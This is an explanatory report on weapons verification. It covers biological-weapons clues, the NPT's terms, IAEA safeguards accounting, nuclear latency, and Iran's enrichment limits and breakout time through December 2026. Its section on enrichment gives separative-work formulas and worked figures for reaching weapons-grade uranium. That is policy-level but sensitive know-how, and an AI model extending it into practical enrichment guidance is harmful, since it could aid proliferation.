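The details came out through criminal investigations and a change of government. Fraud investigators began looking into the project's finances in the early 1990s. In 1997 police arrested its director, Wouter Basson, an army doctor, for allegedly selling ecstasy, and found trunks full of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid era, questioned the project's scientists in public in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

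### Which clues were useful

The best clues were ones that a legitimate plant would seldom produce. The growth medium was much better evidence than a fermentation tank, which every vaccine factory has, or reluctance to admit inspectors, which Pfizer also showed. Inspectors could estimate how much medium a country's hospitals needed, and an honest importer has no reason to forge invoices. Purchases are also harder to hide, because a government that cleans a laboratory before a visit still cannot remove a foreign supplier's records.

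Defectors were the most valuable source on the Soviet programme because they could explain what the work was for, which inspectors have to infer. Wasil and colleagues take the Soviet case as evidence that the BWC relied too heavily on members' own reports. Defectors cannot replace inspection, though, because nobody can arrange a defection, and Pasechnik's came 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

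Routine visits did not expose any of the three programmes. This supports the American argument of 2001 that visits under the proposed protocol would seldom catch a cheat. But visits were useful for testing a specific allegation. The teams in Russia knew from Pasechnik which rooms to ask for, and could compare what they saw with his account. Evans Medical likewise had a specific Russian suspicion to disprove.

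The Iraqi case also suggests that declarations can be worth demanding even from a government that will lie in them. When UNSCOM asked Iraq about its imports, Iraq had to invent a medical explanation, which could be checked. This is evidence against Washington's view that weak inspection would be worse than none, but it is limited because Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and few governments in other circumstances would accept inspectors with UNSCOM's powers.

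### The wrong conclusion in 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, with laboratories mounted on trucks. This conclusion, which helped to justify the invasion of March 2003, was wrong. The Iraq Survey Group found no biological weapons stockpile and no sign that Iraq had planned a new programme after 1996.

Analysts assumed that Iraq still had some weapons, which seemed sensible because it had lied about them for years and could not document their destruction. But the missing records could equally have meant that Iraq had destroyed the weapons carelessly or in secret. Once a government has a reputation for hiding things, finding nothing looks like evidence that it has hidden them well, and the government has almost no way to prove its innocence.

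The story of the truck laboratories came mainly from a defector, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball, who later admitted to making it up. He was believable because he had worked at an engineering centre with a real connection to the old programme. The centre's staff had designed production lines for Al Hakam as well as legitimate plants for purifying seed, according to the Iraq Survey Group. American officials also misused the testimony of a genuine defector, Hussein Kamel. They cited his revelations as a reason to distrust Iraq, but left out his 1995 statement to UN officials that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

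After the invasion, the CIA identified two captured trailers as mobile weapons laboratories. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that they had been built to make hydrogen for weather balloons. Odd equipment had been a sign of weapons work at Al Hakam, but this time analysts who already expected to find weapons misread it.

The UN inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002 came closer to the truth, reporting no evidence of a revived biological programme. They visited the site where Curveball said the trucks were and found nothing to support his account. Washington gave these results little weight, partly because Iraq had fooled inspectors before. This misread the earlier failure. In 1991 the inspectors were looking for a programme they knew very little about, whereas in 2003 they were checking a named building against a detailed description, which visits are much better suited to.

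### Current accusations

The U.S. State Department (2025) accuses two members of the BWC, Russia and North Korea, of having offensive biological weapons programmes. It has lesser concerns about China and Iran.

The department concludes that Russia's government absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. Its public evidence includes expensive renovations at a military institute outside Moscow that once worked on viral weapons, and annual treaty declarations that omit the military's sites. This shows that Russia is secretive and has kept the means to make weapons, but not what the institute does today. The department may have stronger evidence that it cannot publish. Leitenberg and Zilinskas were more cautious in 2012. They called the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory", according to FAS, and said that Russia might still have parts of an offensive programme.

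In *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, written while he was a senior State Department official, Ford (2020) argues that Moscow has broken arms-control agreements more often when relations with the West were tense. However, Washington may also make more accusations at such times. The Soviet record makes the charge against Russia plausible, but the error over Iraq is a reason to want more evidence than a bad record and a refusal to allow inspections.

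Iran is a harder case for the purpose test. The State Department says that Iran keeps the flexibility to turn legitimate health and defence research into weapons production if its leaders ask for it. But the department does not know whether they have given any instruction to maintain this option, and it admits that it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted work from work the treaty would prohibit. A country in that position might be preparing to break the treaty or only running an ordinary pharmaceutical industry.

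The death of Daria Shipilova, a young worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, raised the same problem in autumn 2026. Russian officials said she died of severe pneumonia of unknown origin, and denied that it was plague or that the institute had had an accident. But about 200 of her contacts reportedly went into quarantine or under observation, and three weeks later the authorities had still not answered key questions from the World Health Organization (Young, 2026, *Russia's plague lab mystery*). The United States warned Moscow that its silence ran counter to its international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (Political Wire, 2026).

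A biodefence expert says in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) that Russia's anti-plague institutes have helped to prevent outbreaks and also have a history of supporting the Soviet weapons programme. Even proof of a laboratory accident would therefore not establish whether the work was civilian or military, because a worker can catch plague while developing a vaccine or a weapon.

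## The nuclear bargain: peaceful use in exchange for no weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 draws a more definite line than the biological and chemical treaties. A member without nuclear weapons may mine uranium, enrich it, run reactors and extract plutonium, but it may not make a nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes. In return, it gets a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the countries that already had the bomb promise to negotiate towards giving it up. About 190 countries belong. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea says it has left.

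### The terms of the treaty

The NPT has two classes of member. Article IX, in the text reprinted in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China meet this definition, and no country that built a bomb later can. Under Article I, these five promise not to give nuclear explosives to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them.

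The treaty does not specify when "making" a bomb begins. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate in 1968 that building a prototype or making parts useful only in a bomb would count. Enriching uranium or stockpiling fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction) would not count, provided it was part of a peaceful programme under inspection. On this reading, a country can legally come very close to building a weapon.

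Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards apply to all such material in a country's peaceful activities, but not to every military use. The treaty bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear-powered submarines, so the standard safeguards agreement lets a government withdraw uranium from inspection to fuel a submarine's reactor.

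Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. It does not mention enrichment or reprocessing (the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel), and governments still argue about whether the right covers them. The disarmament promise in Article VI is even vaguer, committing members to negotiate in good faith but setting no deadline.

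Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

### Peaceful nuclear explosions

A nuclear explosive for digging a canal is essentially a bomb, so Article II bans both. In the 1960s the ban looked like a sacrifice, because American and Soviet engineers hoped to use explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas. Article V was meant to compensate by having the nuclear-weapon states carry out such explosions for other members, under international observation and without charging for research and development. No country ever received an explosion under Article V, although the United States conducted 27 tests for its own programme and the Soviet Union more than 120, a few of which sealed runaway gas wells.

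India had refused to join the NPT, objecting to its two classes of member. In May 1974 it set off a device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from a research reactor that used American heavy water. Canada had supplied the reactor after India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. India maintained that it had kept its promise, but Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear aid. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, conceded that the device was a bomb.

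India did not violate the NPT, because it was not a party to it. Older supply agreements failed because they relied on a promise of peaceful use without saying whether an explosion could count as peaceful. If the NPT had made an exception for peaceful explosions, any member could have tested a bomb and claimed it was for engineering.

The countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), the United States began requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities in 1978, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. This condition went further than Article III, which requires safeguards on exported material but not on the rest of the nuclear program of a buyer outside the treaty.

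The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, including peaceful ones. China wanted an exception but settled for a clause that lets members reconsider the matter at a review conference, where a single objection would keep the ban in place. The treaty has still not taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, the NPT's members agreed in 2000 to interpret Article V in light of it. They gave up very little, since by then hardly anyone wanted to use nuclear explosions for engineering.

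### How inspectors count uranium and plutonium

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. The operator of a plant records all the nuclear material that arrives and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. IAEA inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits. The central figure is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

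The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly what a country would need to make its first bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. The deadlines for detecting a loss are shorter for material that is closer to being usable in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
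| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

This kind of accounting suits uranium far better than anthrax, because uranium does not multiply and a country needs kilograms of it.

Measurement errors matter most at large plants. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than it had calculated. After further study, it attributed most of the gap to waste and to overestimates of the plutonium in the fuel, which left 59 kilograms unexplained. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had taken plutonium,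 but it could not have reached that conclusion from the accounts alone.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and spent the 1980s trying to build a bomb. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found all the declared material in place. They did not enter the buildings at Tuwaitha where Iraq was doing weapons work, because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them. Under the safeguards, inspectors could verify the material a country declared, but not whether it had declared everything.

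Iraq moved its nuclear programme into secret plants after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. According to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), Iraq tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods of enriching uranium before settling on electromagnetic separation. The United States had abandoned that method as inefficient after the Second World War, so few people were looking for it, and American intelligence was looking for a reactor. Miller quotes a 1983 CIA report that found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" and concluded that Iraq could get the bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a large reactor. Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the programme.

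Even the declared material was not entirely safe from diversion. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq rushed to extract enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel before inspectors noticed, but the Gulf War stopped that effort too.

The IAEA's main answer was the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary supplementary agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, and any enrichment or reprocessing research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles. Traces of enriched uranium can reveal work that a government has stopped and cleaned up.

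More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but the NPT does not require it, and Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long refused to adopt it. Even under the protocol, Iraq could have hidden its programme much more easily at an unknown remote site than at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already working.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union agreed to help it build a nuclear power station, but work on the station never began. North Korea was already secretly building a different reactor at Yongbyon. Miller reports that the United States spotted it in 1982, two years after construction started, but did not realise until 1984 that it was large enough to be well suited to making plutonium. Satellite images later showed no power lines connected to it.

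Safeguards did work in North Korea, though late. The country did not let inspectors in until 1992, when their samples showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. According to Miller, the IAEA's analysis suggested that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites. North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving notice that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect.

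A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. Kroenig lists Pakistan as a supplier of enrichment technology to North Korea from 1997. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and claimed that it owed only one more day's notice because it had served the rest ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

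The NPT's members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. The more serious problem is that Article X does not require a departing member to give back what it acquired under the treaty. A country can build up its nuclear industry as a member and then leave with its plants, fuel and trained staff. Several governments have proposed requiring departing members to return imported equipment or keep it under safeguards, but the treaty still contains no such rule.

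### Latency and the case of Japan

Latency is the ability to build a forbidden weapon fairly quickly from legally held capabilities. One older index of nuclear capability, based on factors such as engineers and electricity output, gave Colombia the top score in 2001, although it had no means of making fissile material. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) instead counted plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. They found 241 plants begun between 1939 and 2012 in 31 countries, only ten of which went on to build nuclear weapons.

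Not all of the other 21 were running purely civilian power programmes. Of the 31 countries, 22 had built at least some of their plants for military purposes, and 21 had built at least one in secret. Some of the latent countries had tried to make a bomb and given up.

Japan is the usual example of a country that could build nuclear weapons but keeps to the rules. It ratified the NPT in 1976 and accepted the Additional Protocol in 1999. It enriches uranium and has built reprocessing plants, which Kroenig records France helping with from 1971. At the end of 2024 it owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The nearly nine tonnes in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs at eight kilograms each.

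Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb vary widely. An internal government study leaked in 2006 estimated three to five years for a prototype, while foreign analysts often suggest a year or less. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) calls the common phrase "a screwdriver's turn away" a bit of an exaggeration. Making fissile material is by far the hardest step, but Japan would still have to design a warhead and fit it to a missile.

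By the treaty's own test, Japan has kept peaceful use separate from weapons. It has no bomb, it still has nuclear power, and inspectors apply the same rules there as elsewhere. The treaty is only one reason for this. Japan also has American protection, a public that remembers Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and power stations that depend on imported uranium.

Some Japanese officials nonetheless value the option of building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann quotes one in the defence ministry who thought that a North Korean missile landing on Japanese soil would start the process of building them. Two former defence ministers described the country's capability as a deterrent in itself. The NPT does not forbid governments to benefit from being close to a weapon, and it would be hard to write a rule that did while still permitting enrichment.

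It is less certain whether latency deters anyone. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that a latent country was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a military dispute, but called the evidence preliminary. Fuhrmann's later work suggests the benefit depends on restraint. After a country acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant, its rivals' UN votes became 8 to 12 percent more similar to its own if it was not racing for a bomb, and 10 to 32 percent less similar if it was. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that bargaining power is greatest at a middle level of capability, because a country with too little cannot credibly threaten to build a bomb and one with too much cannot credibly promise to stop.

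More countries may build enrichment plants for commercial reasons and thereby gain a latent ability to make nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reports that Russia has over 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity and that governments are considering their own plants as insurance against disrupted supplies. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives other members no clear ground for objecting.

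### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Article IV encourages members to share nuclear technology, and researchers disagree about whether this undermines Article II. Kroenig studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with bomb design, weapons-grade material, or plants for enrichment or reprocessing. In data from 1945 to 2000, receiving it raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by more than 700 percent. Countries that want a bomb are more likely to seek such help, which could make its effect look larger than it is. But among countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase was still 338 percent.

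These figures come from very few cases. Nine countries acquired the bomb in that period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. North Korea, another recipient, has since built one, but the other eight on Kroenig's list, including Japan, have not. Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, argues that recipients still struggle if they lack hands-on experience. Libya bought centrifuge technology and a bomb design from Pakistan's network and then gave up its programme.

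In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor, made a country more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if it faced security threats. Kroenig had left such help out of his measure because he considered it less relevant to weapons.

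Miller objects that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. He looked instead at countries that had reactors running or under construction. The results depend on which of these one counts:

| Country's situation, 1954–2000 | Chance per year of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|
| Power reactor running | 0.17% |
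| No power reactor running | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 0.20% |

The 0.51 percent figure represents only about four countries. Once Miller accounted for wealth and industrial capacity, countries with an energy programme still had 40 percent higher odds of seeking a bomb, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. With so few cases, the data cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

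Miller gives two reasons why power stations might add so little risk. They draw the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and they make sanctions more painful, because 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that wants a bomb may therefore do better without a power programme, as Israel did.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Help with enrichment and reprocessing looks dangerous, but supplying power stations alone does not. Research reactors are the main gap in the evidence, because Miller leaves them out and India's plutonium came from one. A supplier that wanted to honour Article IV at the least risk would probably sell power reactors and fuel, but not the technology for making the fuel.

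### The forecasts and the count

President Kennedy forecast 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, but his forecast was about right for the number with the technology to make material for them. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that 22 countries were operating enrichment or reprocessing plants in 1987, and that the number had changed little since the early 1970s.

North Korea is the only country to have built a bomb after joining the NPT as a state without one. This record is impressive, but partly because India, Israel and Pakistan, which wanted to keep the option, never joined. Alliances also helped. In most of Kroenig's models, countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to get the bomb. American pressure helped too. In the 1970s it wholly or partly blocked sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan,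 or added safeguards to them. Miller suggests that earlier fears of proliferation may have led governments to impose the controls that prevented it.

The treaty's members are finding it harder to agree. Their review conference of April and May 2026 ended without a final document, the third in a row to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes more narrowly that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes.

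Viet's description seems too strong for the missing document, since members' obligations do not depend on that document. The attacks are a more serious problem for the bargain because Iran's facilities were under IAEA safeguards. Other governments may now wonder whether admitting inspectors protects a nuclear programme or only helps an enemy target it.

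## Uranium enrichment limits and the time needed to build a bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on how far a member may enrich uranium, so governments that distrust a particular country have tried to negotiate limits with it. Iran accepted the most detailed set in 2015. Negotiators chose these limits to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

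### Why low enrichment is most of the work

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually with fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. A bomb made from 60 percent uranium is technically possible but would be large and unwieldy, according to *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025).

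These percentages are a poor guide to how close a country is to a bomb, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 has been removed by the time uranium is fit for a power station. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Removing 809 of the uranium-238 atoms raises the share of uranium-235 to 3.67 percent, enough for a power station. Removing another 156 raises it to 20 percent, 23 more to 60 percent, and a final 4 to 90 percent.

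Real plants separate the isotopes less cleanly, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The calculation gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either. The work done is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

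separative work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f)

Here P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails (the depleted leftovers) and feed, and p, t and f are their fractions of uranium-235. Suppose the tails still contain 0.3 percent. Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium then takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium, leaves 217 kilograms of tails, and requires 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 units of work. A country that already has enriched uranium can start further along:

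| Starting material | Kilograms needed for 1 kg of 90% uranium | Units of work still to do | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 218 | 193 | 0% |
| 3.67% | 27 | 69 | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 98% |

The assumption about tails makes little difference. Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent takes 66 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade if the tails are 0.2 percent, and 63 percent if they are 0.4 percent.

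A limit on concentration therefore cannot permit reactor fuel and also keep a country far from weapons-grade uranium. Concentration alone is also a poor measure of danger, because ten tonnes of uranium at 3.67 percent would bring a country much closer to a bomb than a gram at 60 percent. The 2015 negotiators also had to limit the size of the stockpile and the number of centrifuges.

### How to estimate breakout time

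In its simplest form, the estimate is a division:

breakout time = separative work still needed for one bomb ÷ separative work the centrifuges can do in a year

The usual measure of the material needed for one bomb is the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in nearly 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that much from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units. A larger or more enriched stockpile shortens the time needed by reducing the remaining work, and more or better centrifuges shorten it by doing that work faster.

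The breakout estimate does not include the time needed to build the bomb itself. A government with enough weapons-grade uranium would still have to turn it into metal, build a working device and find a way to deliver it, which could take months or more than a year. It might also want several bombs before revealing its intentions. A short breakout time therefore does not mean that a country could quickly have a usable arsenal.

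Secret sites lead to the opposite error, because the calculation covers only the uranium and centrifuges that outsiders know about. Iran began building both of its main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, without telling the IAEA. An opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western leaders exposed Fordow in 2009. A cheating government might well prefer a hidden plant to a declared one monitored by cameras, so a breakout estimate is best read as the warning time for a breakout at declared sites.

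### The 2015 deal

Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The main limits on enrichment took effect in January 2016:

| | Before the deal | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to about 20%, until a temporary halt in 2014 | 3.67% | January 2031 |
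| Stockpile of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | January 2031 |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching uranium | January 2026 |

American officials put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months and wanted to extend it to a year. The formula shows how the limits achieved this. The 300-kilogram limit applied to a uranium compound containing about 203 kilograms of uranium, enough for roughly a quarter of a bomb. Enriching that uranium to weapons grade and making the other three-quarters from natural uranium would have taken about 4,400 units of work. Iran's permitted centrifuges were an old model that could each do about 0.9 units a year. Together they could do about 4,550, so the job would have taken nearly 12 months.

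Iran kept its peaceful nuclear programme. Its power station at Bushehr ran on Russian fuel, and the deal let it import finished fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that needed uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent. Inspectors also gained access to places that ordinary safeguards do not cover, including workshops that made centrifuge parts (for 20 years) and uranium mills (for 25 years).

The deal's expiry dates drew some of the heaviest criticism. Even if everyone had complied, Iran could have begun adding centrifuges in January 2026, and doubling their capacity would have halved the breakout time. Supporters replied that the ban on nuclear weapons never expired and that inspectors would learn a lot in the meantime. Both sides were right about the text but disagreed over whether a delay of 10 to 15 years was worth having.

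Iran kept to the limits while the United States was in the deal. According to *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (Acton, 2026), President Trump's director of national intelligence publicly assessed in 2018 that Iran was complying. Three months later, Trump withdrew and began restoring sanctions. Iran stayed within the main enrichment limits for about another year, then exceeded the limits on stockpile and concentration in July 2019. It resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and reached 60 percent that April.

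Iran went from 3.67 to 60 percent enrichment in less than two years, largely because it still had its plants and trained staff. One weakness of caps, then, is that a country can reverse its concessions quickly. But Iran broke the limits after it had lost most of the economic benefit it had accepted them for, so the episode shows little about whether it would otherwise have complied until 2031.

Acton attributes the deal's success to its precision. It ran to 159 pages, whereas Iran's two earlier agreements with Britain, France and Germany collapsed over vague wording. In 2003 Iran agreed to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities but went on making centrifuge parts and the gas that centrifuges enrich, which the Europeans thought it had promised to stop. In 2004 it agreed to negotiate "objective guarantees" of peaceful use, which the Europeans, but not Iran, took to mean giving up enrichment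 permanently. Precision probably helped in 2015, but the later deal also included the United States, offered far more sanctions relief and let Iran continue enriching, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precision.

### The strikes of June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. On 12 June it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

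The strikes also ended the inspections that had made breakout estimates possible. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law passed in July 2025, citing security concerns and complaining that the agency had not condemned the strikes. In September the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran formally cancelled the arrangement in November, after the agency's board passed a resolution demanding full cooperation. By then, Britain, France and Germany had used a procedure in the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions, and Iran had declared the deal over.

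The IAEA has lost its unbroken record of where the enriched uranium is, which it calls continuity of knowledge. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Davenport thought in 2025 that some centrifuges had probably survived, possibly at that plant. The bombing almost certainly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich, but because of these gaps nobody outside Iran can reliably calculate the breakout time, which was short and fairly well measured before the bombing.

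### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026. The Americans demanded that Iran dismantle its facilities at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, hand over its enriched uranium and accept permanent terms. Iran refused, but offered to lower its enrichment level to 1.5 percent or to pause enrichment for some years, according to *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026). A limit of 1.5 percent would have been a real concession, though it is less strict than it sounds. By the same arithmetic as before, enriching uranium to that level takes more than a third of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

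Officials who described Iran's written proposal said that after a pause of several years, Iran would enrich only to fuel planned reactors and would not accumulate enriched uranium gas. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* argues that the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, misunderstood Iran's positions and probably contributed to Trump's belief that the talks were making no progress. On 28 February, two days after the last round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and nuclear facilities were again among the targets.

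After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, in which Iran repeated its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, with "down-blending on site" under IAEA supervision as the minimum, according to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). They left enrichment to talks that were supposed to produce a final deal within 60 days.

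Down-blending means mixing highly enriched uranium with natural or depleted uranium to lower its concentration. Diluting Iran's material from 60 to 3.67 percent would increase the enrichment work left to reach weapons grade about 15-fold. It would also produce roughly eight tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about 40 times what the 2015 deal allowed Iran to keep. Iran Watch's *The U.S.-Iran MoU* notes that the memorandum did not require Iran to export this material or eliminate its stockpile. Down-blending would lengthen the time Iran needs to build a bomb, but Iran could reverse it with enough working centrifuges, so its value depends on what else a deal limits.

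The memorandum also committed Iran to keep the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme but did not define the term. Acton asks whether Iran could dig out buried uranium and call it an environmental clean-up. Inspectors were absent from the bombed sites when the leaders signed, so the clause arguably allowed their absence to continue. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Iran just basically put its wish list into this'*, describes the result as a free pass on treaty violations until a final deal.

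Fighting resumed within about two weeks, when the United States accused Iran of attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. The 60 days ended on 17 August without an agreement, so nobody found out how well the wording would work.

### The position in December 2026

Iran and the United States have no nuclear deal, and Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) reports that most of it is thought to be underground at Isfahan. In the quarter before its November board meeting, the IAEA inspected only Bushehr, which the bombing had not damaged.

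Public statements from Tehran have become less flexible. On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised nuclear talks (Xinhua, *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader*, 2026). The next day he called it unacceptable to stop enrichment or hand over nuclear material (Xinhua, *Iran's nuclear industry never stopped*, 2026).

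Mediators are still working toward a deal. According to *An Iran-US deal is still possible* (Higashi, 2026), the United States wants a single agreement that would reopen the Strait of Hormuz, bring back inspectors and dispose of the uranium, while Iran wants to proceed in stages. In early November, Iranian officials were reportedly reviewing specific nuclear proposals from the mediators, so Eslami's remarks may be partly a bargaining position.

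### Zero enrichment or a cap

The United States and Israel argue for zero enrichment partly because Iran has no obvious need to enrich uranium. Iran's one nuclear power station uses Russian fuel, and many countries with nuclear power buy their fuel abroad. Vice President JD Vance asked in October why a country that did not want a bomb would need uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, goes further and says Iran must give up its entire nuclear programme.

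Any useful cap on enrichment leaves most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb legal, which strengthens the case for a total ban. A ban also looks easier to police, because a single working centrifuge would be a violation and inspectors would not need to measure concentrations or argue about the size of a stockpile. A legal enrichment industry also trains people and buys parts that a secret plant could use.

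Iran regards enrichment as part of its right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV. In November 2025 its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the right "undeniable", and an adviser to the supreme leader said that Iran would negotiate the degree of enrichment but not enrichment itself. Iranian officials also distrust foreign suppliers. Iran invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and, after its 1979 revolution, never received the uranium it expected. Vance's question is an argument against enriching to 60 percent. It does not really answer Iran's case for enriching at all, since Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 percent in 2015.

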